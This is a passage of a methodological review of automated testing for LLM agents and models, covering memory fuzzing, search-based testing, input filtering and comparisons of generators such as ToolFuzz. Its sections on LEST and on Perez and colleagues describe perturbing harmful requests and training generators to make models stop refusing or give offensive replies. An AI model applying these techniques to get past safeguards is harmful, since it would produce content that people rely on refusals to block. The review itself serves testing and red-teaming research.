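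Three of the researchers checked the specifications FLARE used by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct, which is good evidence that the specifications described what the systems were supposed to do. The researchers did not check whether users would send the starting tasks.

### Fuzzing an agent's memory

The best evidence on coverage comes from U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for agent memory. Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new request. U-Fuzz, presented in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), looks for cases where the stored facts are correct but the agent uses them badly. It starts with a question and a set of memories, then changes either the question or the memories. If the question is "Where does Emma live?", U-Fuzz might reword it, ask about Bob instead, or ask for something that isn't in memory. It might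 also keep the question and add a memory that Emma has moved from Chicago to Seattle, in which case the agent should answer Seattle.

U-Fuzz decides which tests to build on by looking at the ranked list of memories that the agent retrieved. For a reworded question, it gives the test a priority of

$$s = \frac{c + n + d}{3}$$

Here $c$ is the share of retrieved memories that no earlier test in the round had reached, $n$ is 1 if this exact ranked list is new and 0 otherwise, and $d$ measures how much the ranking differs from the one for the original question. For the other kinds of change, U-Fuzz leaves out $d$ and divides by two.

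Suppose a reworded question retrieves five memories that earlier tests have already reached, but in a new order, with $d = 0.4$. A fuzzer guided only by coverage would discard this test, because $c = 0$. U-Fuzz gives it a priority of $(0 + 1 + 0.4)/3 \approx 0.47$ and keeps it, because rewording a question shouldn't change which memories matter, and a big change in their ranking is therefore suspicious.

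Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with four other methods, including random changes and a model that picks the tests it predicts are most likely to fail. The two most informative comparisons are with a fuzzer guided only by coverage and with a model that writes and selects the changes without guidance. Each method had 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The table gives the number of distinct failures, averaged over three trials, and, in brackets, the share of memories reached.

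| Memory system | Unguided model | Coverage only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 22.0 (47%) | 27.7 (59%) | 45.3 (62%) |
| A-Mem | 29.7 (39%) | 31.3 (54%) | 73.3 (55%) |
| Graphiti | 27.3 (35%) | 30.3 (47%) | 62.0 (46%) |
| MemOS | 26.0 (45%) | 30.0 (65%) | 53.7 (67%) |

Reaching more memories did not increase the number of failures found by the same proportion. On A-Mem, coverage guidance reached over a third more memories than the unguided model but found only about 5% more failures. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, coverage guidance on Mem0 raised the share of memories reached from 42% to 60% but found one fewer failure. U-Fuzz reached about as many memories as the coverage-guided fuzzer and found between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many failures on LoCoMo. An agent may recall a memory correctly for one question and miss it for the next, so reaching a memory once shows little about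 how reliably the agent uses it.

The extra signals may not account for all of U-Fuzz's advantage over the coverage-guided fuzzer. U-Fuzz also tries every kind of change it can make to each question and memory before trying further variations, which the other fuzzer may not have done. But when Meng and colleagues removed individual signals from U-Fuzz, the results supported their view that coverage mainly helps it reach new memories, while the other two signals help it find different behaviour among memories it has already reached.

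Some of the failures would not affect a user. For example, if U-Fuzz updates a fact and the old version still ranks above the new one, this counts as a failure even if the agent answers correctly. The researchers therefore also ran a test in which U-Fuzz had access only to the final answers, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two of the memory systems. U-Fuzz still found more failures than random changes or the unguided model did.

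U-Fuzz checks each test before running it. For instance, when a question has been reworded, a program confirms that it is still about the same fact, person and period. If a memory was supposed to disappear, the program confirms that it is gone. These checks don't depend on the agent's answer, so U-Fuzz can't discard a test because its result is inconvenient. The checks are stricter than SafeAudit's, but they also involve no human rating, and they do more to ensure that the expected answer is right than that the question is natural.

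### Searching for bad answers

A search can reward tests for coming close to a failure, rather than for reaching something new, as coverage does. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test assistants that find places for drivers. It also tests the safety of language models without tools.

STELLAR describes each request by a set of features. It uses 13 for the driving assistants, including the type of place, the minimum rating, the politeness of the request and whether words are missing. The 13 features allow 11,664,000 combinations. A model turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words, such as a polite question about an Italian bar with a rating of 4.

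The search is a simplified imitation of evolution. It starts with 20 random combinations and scores the assistant's answers. It then favours the combinations that got the worst answers, and makes new ones by mixing their features and changing some at random. For example, if requests for an Italian restaurant and a German bar both get bad answers, the search might swap the cuisines and try an Italian bar.

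Sorokin and colleagues gave STELLAR and the baselines the same time, two hours for the safety tests and three for the driving assistants. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many. One baseline picked features at random, and another tried to cover combinations of four features systematically. The safety tests also used ASTRAL, an earlier generator guided by coverage, as a baseline. The result shows that search beats random choice of features, but it doesn't show that search beats direct prompting, because no baseline simply asked a model for requests that would fail.

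ASTRAL found more failures than the random and systematic methods with only two of the six language models. This result agrees with the memory study but is weaker evidence, because ASTRAL used its own smaller set of features, which could explain the difference.

Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped the failing requests from all methods by similarity and counted how many groups each method had reached. In the safety tests of DeepSeek-V3, random choice reached 89% of the groups and STELLAR reached 79%. STELLAR reached more groups than random choice with only one of the six models, GPT-5-chat (98% versus 96%). A search that keeps returning to what worked will find many requests that expose the same problem, and the later ones may add little that is useful to a developer.

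A search guided by a score will also exploit quirks in that score. For the driving assistants, a model rates each answer on relevance, brevity and whether it offers a next step, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. An answer fails if its total is below 0.75. A relevant answer that offers a next step but scores zero for brevity gets 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, so it fails even if it recommends a perfect restaurant. STELLAR also found 91% of the cases in which the call to BMW's assistant failed altogether. Some of those may have been ordinary outages, but the search would still have generated more requests like those.

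STELLAR is the only one of these generators whose test requests people rated for validity. Before the main experiment, two experts reviewed 50 requests for the driving assistants and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. This suggests that the model usually writes valid requests, but invalid ones could still make up a larger share of the failures. With GPT-5-chat, about 24% of STELLAR's tests failed. If 6.5% of all the tests were invalid and every invalid one failed, they would make up 27% of the failures. The search could raise this share further, because it favours requests that get bad answers, and garbled requests tend to get them.

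An expert with seven years of experience testing such systems later reviewed the failures of BMW's assistant. He considered all nine types realistic and had already seen six of them often. Two were new to him, including one in which the assistant told the driver to apply a filter called "payment:card". Because he judged the types of failure, his assessment supports the claim that they occur in real cars, but we can't infer from it how many of the requests that triggered them a driver would make.

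## How are invalid inputs detected and removed?

Testers usually remove invalid inputs in stages. They run quick automatic checks first, then manually review only what is left, often just the reported failures. A valid request must be well formed, make sense, be realistic and have a known right answer, and no single check covers all four requirements.

### Starting from real data

Avoiding invalid inputs is better than filtering them out later. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tools for companies' internal software and tests them with generated requests. A language model has no record of which customers or accounts are in a company's database, so it makes them up. A request that names a made-up customer reads well, but the tool finds nothing, and the tester can't easily tell whether the tool is broken or the customer doesn't exist.

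ToolSmith avoids this by writing each request in two steps. A model first writes the sentence with a placeholder for the data, such as a user's ID. It then searches the specification of the company's service for an operation that returns suitable data, and writes a short program that fetches a real value to replace the placeholder. If the tool is supposed to change something, another program queries the service afterwards to confirm the change.

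Vakudavathu and colleagues report no experiment, so they give no evidence of how many invalid inputs this prevents. It should work well against requests that fail only because the data is missing. For instance, it would have replaced the folder name that repeats "frontend" with a folder that exists. But a request with a real value can still be unrealistic, since few customers know their internal ID. Tests that use only existing records also don't show how the agent handles a mistyped account number, so testers need separate tests with records known to be missing.

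SafeAudit, the generator by Chen and colleagues, uses a weaker form of grounding. Its specification describes the structure of the data, for example that a doctor has a name, a specialty, a location and a list of free appointments. The model then invents the doctors. This is enough when the tools are simulated and each test supplies its own data, but with a live booking service the agent would search for doctors who don't exist.

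### Rules and duplicate checks

A program can check the form of a generated request with very little computation. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes a contest between generators that test an assistant for a car manual. The organisers accepted a request only if it had fewer than 25 words and every word was in an English spelling dictionary. They also used a small model to convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded a request as a repeat if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to that of an earlier request.

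These rules would stop both of the prompts that Milev and colleagues call degenerate. The path with dozens of "../" isn't made of English words, and the folder name contains "dpkg", which is unlikely to be in a dictionary. Requests for the nearest black hole or alien spaceship would pass, because they are short and correctly spelt.

The dictionary rule also removes things that real users type, such as misspellings, product names and abbreviations. This could have hidden the fault in the map tool. Two of the four requests for grocery stores near San Jose shorten the city to "SJ", and one of those was the only request that found any shops. If a spelling check had removed both, only two requests with the same empty result would have remained, so ToolFuzz's output check would have found no disagreement and would not have reported the fault.

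Near-duplicate inputs aren't invalid, but removing them saves time and keeps a tester from counting the same fault more than once. ToolFuzz compares wordings that are meant to be near-duplicates, so a tester should remove near-duplicates between sets of wordings but not within a set.

Some inputs have to satisfy more complicated rules. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for programming problems, uses a language model to write a Python function that removes every input that breaks the problem's constraints, such as the allowed range of a number. Unlike a model that checks inputs one by one, the function always returns the same result for the same input, and a person can read it to find mistakes.

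For an agent's tools, the result would depend on where the model finds the constraints. A function based on the map tool's source code would reject any query of 100 characters or more, which would hide the fact that the documentation omits this limit. A function based on the documentation would correctly accept the long query. But documentation can also be too narrow. A function based on the fairy-tale summariser's documentation would reject Winnie-the-Pooh, and the tester would lose the request that exposes the problem.

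### Likelihood scores for images

Rules about form can't detect a well-formed input that is unlike anything the system normally receives. Researchers who tested image classifiers tried to detect such inputs with generative models, which learn what the training images look like.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If the model has learned from handwritten digits, it rebuilds digits well and most other images badly, so an image that is rebuilt badly is suspected of being out of distribution. To choose the cut-off, they gave the model digits and pictures of clothing and took the value that best separated the two.

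On average, 42% of the images from three test generators were invalid by this measure. The generators were designed to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Across several kinds of coverage, the invalid images matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. In a network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%. Another 100 valid images might also have raised it, but a tester who looked only at coverage would have had no reason to exclude the invalid ones.

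Whether an image was judged valid depended heavily on the generative model used. For digit images generated by DLFuzz, the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of the images for three of the classifiers and less than 1% for a fourth. Another generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of the images.

Riccio and Tonella compared the verdicts of two validators, SelfOracle and the one from Dola and colleagues, with human judgement. They ran both validators on images from five generators and recruited 220 people, assigning two to each image. The validators accepted 84% of the images. When the two people agreed, the validators matched their judgement 78% of the time.

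That is less impressive than it sounds, because people accepted about 88% of the images, averaged over the three datasets. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than either real validator did.

SelfOracle was particularly poor at telling valid images from invalid ones. It rejected 29 images that people also considered invalid, all of them house numbers from one generator, but it also rejected all 46 of that generator's valid images. Across the other combinations of generator and dataset, it rejected 61 valid images and none of the 65 invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella had set it to reject very few normal images, which partly explains why it missed so many invalid ones.

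People judged whether they could recognise a digit, while the validators measured how closely an image resembled the training data. The handwritten digits in that data have a black background, so a little grey noise could get an image rejected even though the digit was still easy to read. When the training data was a large and varied collection of photographs, the autoencoder could rebuild almost anything, and both validators accepted incoherent images that people rejected.

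This also casts doubt on the 42% figure. When Riccio and Tonella applied Dola and colleagues' validator to DLFuzz's digits, it rejected 59 of the 99 images that both people had accepted. Many of the images that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid may therefore have been readable. Their finding about coverage still applies to unfamiliar images, but it is weaker evidence about meaningless ones.

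Neither validator could detect whether an image still had its original label. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images did. People accepted 90% of the images from a generator called Sinvad, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1, the image looks normal and passes the check. The classifier correctly answers "1", but the tester records a failure because the expected answer is still 5.

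### Likelihood scores for text

Replacing words in generated text can also change the right answer or make the text read unnaturally. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) studied generators that replace words in a sentence on the assumption that the right answer stays the same. They tested language classifiers with 8,000 of these sentences and found 3,262 reported errors. People then checked a sample of 500. In 44% of the sample, the right answer had changed, so the report was a false alarm. Only 15% of the sentences both kept their meaning and read naturally.

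AEON gives each generated sentence separate scores for similarity and naturalness. To measure similarity, it compares the whole original sentence with the whole new one, and also compares the few words around each change, because changing one word has little effect on the whole-sentence score when the sentence is long. In one example, a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged" becomes one about a phone that is "100% indicted". "Charged" can mean "indicted", but not when it describes a phone.

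For naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and has a language model estimate how likely that word is, given the rest of the sentence. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ and there are $N$ words, the score is

$$0.6 \min_i p_i + 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The first term keeps one very odd word from disappearing in the average. Sentences that score below 0.21 are discarded.

Filtering with both scores reduced the share of reports that were false alarms from 44% to 26%. Huang and colleagues don't say how many genuine errors the filter also removed.

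The similarity score compares a sentence with its original, so a tester can't use it on a request that a model wrote from scratch. A tester could use it to compare ToolFuzz's wordings with each other, but the cut-off would have to depend on the task. For example, changing "at home" to "at cinema" in a film review changes where the reviewer was but not whether the review is positive. Names are a particular problem for agents, because emailing Jack instead of Tom is a serious mistake, yet Huang and colleagues found that a widely used model gave "Tom" and "Jack" a similarity of 0.978.

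The naturalness score works on any text, but it can fail on the most obviously degenerate inputs. Language models become very confident about a word that keeps repeating. Suppose a string starts with ten strange words, each with a probability of 0.001, and then repeats one word 90 times with a probability of 0.9. The average probability is about 0.81, so the score is

$$0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.81 \approx 0.32$$

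This score is well above the cut-off of 0.21, although a simple word limit would have rejected the string. The score also fails to detect the problem with the input about the nearest black hole, because nothing is wrong with the sentence itself.

### Asking a language model

Detecting that a fluent request is absurd takes some knowledge of the world, and language models have plenty of it. Testers have used these models to judge a request's content, rate how human it sounds and rewrite it.

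*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes a filter for conversations that test whether an agent notices how much time has passed. GPT-4.1 removed a conversation if the user explicitly told the agent to call a tool in the last question, or if the earlier messages didn't contain what the agent needed to answer. People then inspected every remaining conversation. ChainFuzzer would benefit from the rule against tool instructions, because its repaired prompts often specify which tool to use next.

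A model can also check whether the recorded answer fits the request. In *SynAE* (2026), a model reads a conversation and the tool calls recorded as correct, then answers yes or no to whether those calls achieve what the user wanted. A partly correct sequence counts as a no. This could catch a changed label, which a likelihood score can't, but the tester can't learn from a yes or no why the model rejected the calls.

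*Firefly* (2026), which generates tool-calling tasks from real online services, provides one of the few direct tests of how good these judgements are. It mixed 50 tasks that its model had accepted with 50 that the model had rejected, and people assessed all 100 without knowing which were which. A good task had to be clear enough to act on, have exactly one defensible answer, and have a recorded answer that the tool's output supported. Of the accepted tasks, 78% met all three conditions, compared with 38% of the rejected ones. The model was clearly better than chance, but it accepted a fair number of bad tasks and rejected many good ones.

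Realism is harder to judge because there is no correct answer to compare with. In *PQR* (2026), which generates questions that make a question-answering agent fail, three models from different companies rate how human each question sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. That is good enough to compare generators, but the models could still misjudge many individual questions. A question can also sound human even if the agent's users wouldn't ask it.

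A tester can calibrate such a judge by giving it real messages too. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, has a judge choose which of two anonymous conversations contains the more human-sounding user. It also has the judge compare a human conversation with itself, which gives an idea of the highest score real behaviour can get. The same check would be useful before setting a cut-off for test requests. If real users' messages average 3.5 out of 5, a cut-off of 4 will probably reject most of them.

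A model can rewrite an artificial request instead of discarding it. Milev and colleagues do this in ToolFuzz's correctness tests because their generator sometimes copied details such as full file paths into requests. They give a model several wordings of a request and tell it to make them sound as if a person had written them, neither too specific nor too vague.

Rewriting can make a request more realistic but change its meaning. Only two of the four requests about a law student's assignment have the full path, possibly because the model shortened it in the other two. ToolFuzz doesn't instruct the model to preserve the meaning, and has no later step that checks whether it changed.

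### The effect of the generator on a filter

The quality of a filtered test set depends as much on the generator as on the filter. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of valid inputs and 20% of invalid ones, and a generator produces 1,000 candidates. If only 100 are valid, the filter keeps 90 of those and 180 of the invalid ones. That makes 270 inputs, of which a third are valid. If 500 of the candidates are valid, the same filter keeps 450 of them and 100 invalid ones, so 82% of the 550 are valid. In general, if a share $p$ of the candidates is valid, the share after filtering is

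$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.2(1-p)}$$

With the weaker generator, a better filter that keeps only 10% of invalid inputs would raise the valid share of the inputs that pass from a third to a half. Improving the generator so that half of its candidates are valid would raise that share much more, which is a good reason to start from real data.

If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, adding a second filter with the same error rates would leave 81 valid inputs and 36 invalid ones from the weaker generator, or 69% valid. However, two language models with similar instructions will probably accept many of the same fluent but invalid inputs, so combining a word limit with a model is likely to work better than using two models.

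Real filters may also be worse than this one. The error rates of the model in *Firefly* can't be calculated from the paper's figures alone, because they depend on how many tasks the model accepted. If it accepted half, it kept about 67% of the good tasks and 26% of the bad ones.

Even when most test inputs are valid, most of the reported failures can come from invalid ones. Of the 550 inputs from the better generator, 100 (18%) are invalid. If the tester's oracle reported a failure for 10% of the valid inputs and 50% of the invalid ones, 45 reports would come from valid inputs and 50 from invalid ones.

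### Human review of reported failures

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a method for testing chat models. A program created variants of 97 harmful requests that a model should refuse by swapping words, paraphrasing and making similar edits. Four automatic checks then rejected variants that were ungrammatical, much less fluent than the original, too different in meaning or nearly identical to another variant. After further selection, the researchers sent the remaining 1,836 variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

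Three classifier models voted on whether each response was a refusal. In 312 cases, the chat model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the changed version. Three researchers then reviewed every case and confirmed only 19 of them (6.1%).

| Result of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The request no longer had the same harmful intent | 159 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
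| Unclear, or the reviewers could not agree | 40 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

The 159 cases in the first row are invalid inputs because the requests were harmless and the model was right to answer them. The 94 in the second row are classifier mistakes, which no input filter would have prevented. The reviewers didn't assess the responses in the first row, so the classifiers may have misjudged some of those too. If a perfect filter had removed all 159 invalid inputs, 153 reports would have remained, and only 19 of them (12%) would have been confirmed failures. Even if all 40 undecided cases were real failures, the total would be 59, or 19% of all 312 reports.

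The automatic checks looked much better on a sample that wasn't selected for failures. Moshood and colleagues reviewed 150 such changed requests and found that 89% had kept their harmful intent. Among the 312 reported failures, only 28% clearly had. Models are most likely to answer requests that have lost their harmful meaning, so these requests are overrepresented among the reported failures.

All 150 requests in the sample had passed the tests for grammar and fluency, but only 66% met the reviewers' standard for being understandable.

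As in the tests by Cho and colleagues, repeating the requests would not have removed the false alarms. The researchers sent each request behind the 312 reports four more times, and the classifiers again counted about 80% of the responses as compliant.

LEST tested refusals by chat models without tools, so its 6.1% figure can't be applied to agents. But the selection effect should also occur with agents wherever an invalid input is more likely than a valid one to produce a reported failure.

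Human reviewers also make mistakes. The three researchers' agreement on the reported failures was 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reviewed only cases that the classifiers had flagged, so nobody knows how many real failures the classifiers missed.

Reviewers of test inputs for agents need to know about the tool and its data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Two of the researchers used the website behind each tool to check that the data required by a test existed. They then checked whether the automated judge had overlooked a feature of the tool that would explain its behaviour. The automated audit covered 63 tools, but the researchers had time to review only 15, with 198 test cases, and published results only for those.

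Some review can be faster. In the AEON study, three people checked each of the 500 sentences for a total of £300, or 60 pence per sentence. Paid volunteers can judge whether a request is clear and sounds natural, leaving the specialists free to check the facts. Both groups need to see some requests from an agent's users to be sure what those users ask.

### Valid failures that filters discard

A filter can also discard valid inputs, and this mistake is easy to miss because reviewers rarely look at what was removed. In the example with 500 valid candidates, the filter discards 50. If those 50 were a random sample, the tester would lose about a tenth of the failures. But filters tend to reject unusual requests, which agents may handle worse. Suppose 40% of the 50 discarded requests would have exposed a failure, compared with 10% of the 450 kept. The tester would then find 45 failures and miss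 another 20, which is almost a third of the total.

In the image experiments, for example, the generator DeepXplore produced 75 altered digits that the classifier got wrong and that both human assessors accepted as digits. People still saw the original digit in 92% of these, so nearly all were real classifier errors. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of the 75. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the classifier had few problems with noisy backgrounds, when it had many.

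Filters for agent inputs are likely to wrongly remove requests with spelling mistakes, requests from people writing in a second language, and requests with rare but reasonable aims, such as looking for a recipe on arXiv. Real users send these requests, so a filter that tends to keep fluent, typical English will make tests overstate how well an agent works for them.

Strict selection can also remove every changed version of a request. Moshood and colleagues wanted their changed requests to differ clearly from the originals and from each other. The level of difference they chose left 10 of the 97 original requests with no changed version, and a stricter level would have left 49 with none.

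A tester can label suspicious inputs instead of deleting them, still run the agent on them, and have a person review some of the failures. This takes more agent runs, but it shows whether deleting these inputs would hide important failures. Running a few hundred real requests through the filter is also useful, if the developer has logs and permission to use them. If the filter rejects 30% of those requests, its cut-off is too strict, regardless of how it performs on generated ones.

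## Do targeted generators find more real failures than simple ones?

Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with two simple generators, and all three found about the same number of distinct runtime errors. ToolFuzz found far more correctness failures, but it also had a better oracle, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from its prompts.

The tests covered 32 LangChain tools that work without an API key and 35 tools that the researchers wrote, 33 for runtime failures and two for correctness failures. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o also wrote the simple generators' prompts, and was given the tool's source code in the white-box version but not in the gray-box one.

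### Runtime failures

| | Gray-box | White-box | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 28,824 | 20,440 | 3,297 |
| Prompts that caused an error | 11,326 (39%) | 6,939 (34%) | 999 (30%) |
| Distinct errors | 38 | 42 | 41 |

The simple generators had higher hit rates, but most of their failing prompts repeated errors they had already found. The gray-box generator produced about 298 failing prompts for every distinct error, the white-box generator 165, and ToolFuzz 24.

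Milev and colleagues call ToolFuzz significantly more effective because it used only a ninth as many prompts as the gray-box generator and a sixth as many as the white-box one. But the simple generators may not have needed all their prompts. The published figures are totals, so the gray-box generator could have found most of its 38 errors in the first few thousand prompts and mostly repeats in the other 25,000.

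Spread evenly over 65 tools, ToolFuzz's prompts come to about 51 per tool and the gray-box generator's to about 443. Suppose that one in 20 of the prompts for a tool triggers a certain error. The chance of finding it with 51 prompts is

$$1 - 0.95^{51} \approx 0.93,$$

so the other 392 prompts would add little. If only one in 100 prompts triggers the error, 51 prompts have a 40% chance of finding it and 443 have a 99% chance. The real saving therefore depends on how many of the simple generators' errors were rare. A graph of distinct errors against prompts would settle this.

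The totals also leave out some of ToolFuzz's work. Its fuzzer calls the tool directly many times before a model writes any prompt, and Milev and colleagues give no figure for these calls. They use almost no resources when the tool copies a file, but when it searches PubMed, each call is a request to an external server that may be slow or limit the rate of requests. ToolFuzz probably still used fewer resources overall, because running an agent takes far more than calling a tool, but nobody can calculate the difference.

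### Different methods, different errors

Milev and colleagues also counted the tools in which each method found each type of error. The table adds their figures for the LangChain tools and the custom ones.

| Type of error | Gray-box | White-box | ToolFuzz | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output parsing | 10 | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong type of argument | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong syntax in argument | 5 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
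| HTTP error | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Specific to the tool | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Tool's output too long | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 35 | 37 | 61 |

The combined count for tool-specific errors can't be quite right, because the three methods together found at most seven. Even so, the methods clearly complement each other. ToolFuzz found 37 of about 60 combinations of tool and error, so a tester who used only ToolFuzz would have missed more than a third.

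Some of the errors ToolFuzz missed may not matter. The simple generators' biggest lead is in output parsing errors, which in LangChain usually mean that the agent software couldn't read the model's reply as either a tool call or an answer. A strange prompt can easily cause a strange reply, and the fault is then in the model or the agent software, not the tool. Without output parsing errors, the totals are 17 for the gray-box generator, 24 for the white-box one and 34 for ToolFuzz. ToolFuzz does much better on this measure than on the count of distinct errors.

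ToolFuzz's lead is largest in HTTP errors, but a web service outage, rather than the prompt, may have caused some of them.

These counts also include errors from prompts that users might never send, so they can't show which method found the most errors that users would run into.

### Correctness failures

| | Gray-box | White-box | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 7,308 | 9,701 | 2,521 |
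| Reported failures | 124 | 178 | 1,156 |
| True failures | 11 | 15 | 622 |
| False discovery rate | 91% | 92% | 46% |

A developer would have to read about 12 reports from the simple generators to find one true failure, but only about two from ToolFuzz.

The ToolFuzz abstract claims that the tool found 20 times as many erroneous inputs as the simple generators. The counts of true failures support this. ToolFuzz found 57 times as many as the gray-box generator, 41 times as many as the white-box one, and 24 times as many as both together. Its lead per prompt is even larger, at one true failure for every four prompts, compared with one in about 650 for the simple generators. But the claim holds only for correctness failures. For runtime failures, the gray-box generator produced 11 times as many failing prompts as ToolFuzz.

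### The effect of the oracle

These results include a failure only if the oracle reports it, and the simple generators' judge had much less information than ToolFuzz's oracle. Of the three reasons Milev and colleagues give for ToolFuzz's success, two concern the oracle (the comparison of wordings and the expected answer) and one concerns the prompts.

The simple generators' judge reported a failure in fewer than 2% of runs, while ToolFuzz's oracle reported one in 46%. Milev and colleagues checked only the reported failures by hand, so nobody knows how many wrong answers the weaker judge missed. If agents had given wrong answers to 5% of the simple generators' 17,009 prompts, there would have been about 850 failures, more than ToolFuzz found, and the judge would have missed nearly all of them.

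The simple prompts may also have caused few wrong answers. For example, one asks for the nearest time machine rental, and an agent that reports finding none has answered correctly. The published results fit either explanation.

The researchers could have separated the two effects by swapping the oracles. ToolFuzz's oracle needs only four or five rewordings of each prompt, which a model can write for the simple generators' prompts, and the weaker judge can mark ToolFuzz's prompts unchanged. If the simple prompts produced hundreds of true failures under ToolFuzz's oracle, most of the difference would be due to the oracle. An easier check would be to read 200 of the runs that the weaker judge passed.

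Reviewers checking by hand could disagree about whether a failure is real. For example, one of ToolFuzz's failing prompts is a request for the latest research findings on cancer treatment, and they may have different views on how recent a paper has to be. Reviewers who know which method generated a prompt may also unintentionally favour their own method.

### How many faults did ToolFuzz find?

ToolFuzz's 622 true failures are a count of failing prompts, and several prompts can expose the same fault. For example, the request for the latest cancer research and the earlier request for cancer papers from 2020 both fail because the PubMed tool's documentation omits the syntax for dates. Adding that syntax to the documentation would fix both.

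ToolFuzz makes such repeats on purpose so that it can compare several wordings. If each set has four or five wordings, the 1,156 reported prompts make up about 230 to 290 sets. Several sets can also share a fault, so there might be no more than a few dozen distinct faults. The simple generators' 26 true failures may include repeats too, but removing them would lower the count by much less. ToolFuzz would probably still find more distinct faults, though not 24 times as many.

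An example with a route-finding tool shows how much results depend on how failures are counted. Milev and colleagues asked for the driving distance from Paris to Lyon in five wordings. The tool returned the correct distance, about 465 kilometres, for some wordings and about 939 for others. Their listing shows the wrong distance for four of the five wordings. But the tool's own output gives the wrong distance for a route from "City of Paris", a phrase only one wording used, so the listing has almost certainly swapped the two groups.

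The example therefore contains one fault and one wrong answer across five prompts. If all five count as reported failures, four are false alarms, and sets like this could account for part of ToolFuzz's 46% false discovery rate. But in the search for grocery stores near San Jose, one fault produced three wrong answers out of four.

Milev and colleagues also don't report what share of the failing prompts a user might send. They didn't rate a random sample from each method, so the 622 may include many requests like the one for a hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy.

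Ananto and colleagues have since run ToolFuzz on 273 MCP servers with GPT-4.1-mini. It reported runtime failures in 200 tools and correctness failures in 114. In total, 237 tools on 92 servers had at least one kind of reported failure. The researchers did not check the correctness failures by hand. Because MCP servers run as separate processes, ToolFuzz couldn't trace how the code uses an argument, so it built arguments only from their declared types. The experiment shows that ToolFuzz reports problems in many published tools even without this tracing, which is one of its main parts. It doesn't show that ToolFuzz does better than a plain prompt, because the researchers ran no simple generator for comparison.

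### More failures or more kinds of failure?

The trade-off between hit rate and variety predates tool-using agents. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot give offensive replies. Its simple generator, a language model that continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone", wrote 500,000 questions. A classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive.

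They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. A generator trained this way can end up repeating the one question that works best, so they also penalised it for drifting from the model it started as. The training minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{KL}}$ grows as the generator's choice of words moves away from the original model's, $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the replies become more offensive, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.3$, over 40% of the questions got an offensive reply, more than ten times the simple generator's rate. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

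People ask that question, so it is a valid input, but a developer learns little more from a thousand versions of it than from one. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 lowered the hit rate and increased variety, bringing both to about the level of questions written by people paid to provoke the chatbot.

A method that needs much less compute also worked. Perez and colleagues put five of the simple generator's earlier questions into its prompt, favouring those that had led to offensive replies. This raised the share of questions that drew offensive replies and kept roughly the same variety. The same classifier judged the replies for every method, so the differences between methods come from the questions, unlike those in the ToolFuzz experiment.

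Newer experiments also gave mixed results. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) followed up their work on STELLAR, the evolutionary search for bad answers, in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They tested five systems with models that include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave every method two hours and the same judge, and ran each one six times. On a navigation assistant based on GPT-5, the search found 209 failures on average and random choice of features found 56. But on a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating, also with GPT-5, two versions of the search designed for variety found 31 and 29 failures, and random choice found 32.

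To compare how varied the failures were, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar ones and drew samples of equal size from each method. The original search covered an average of 72% of the groups, compared with 78% for random choice. A new version of the search, which rewards tests that differ from the failures already found, also covered 78% and found more failures than random choice in most of the experiments.

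Equal samples show how varied a method's failures are, but not how many kinds it finds in total. A search that finds 209 failures may cover more kinds than random choice does with 56, even if its failures are more alike. Variety in equal samples matters more to a developer who will read only 50 reports, while the total number of kinds matters more to one who can group all the failures automatically.

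### Realistic prompts can still cause failures

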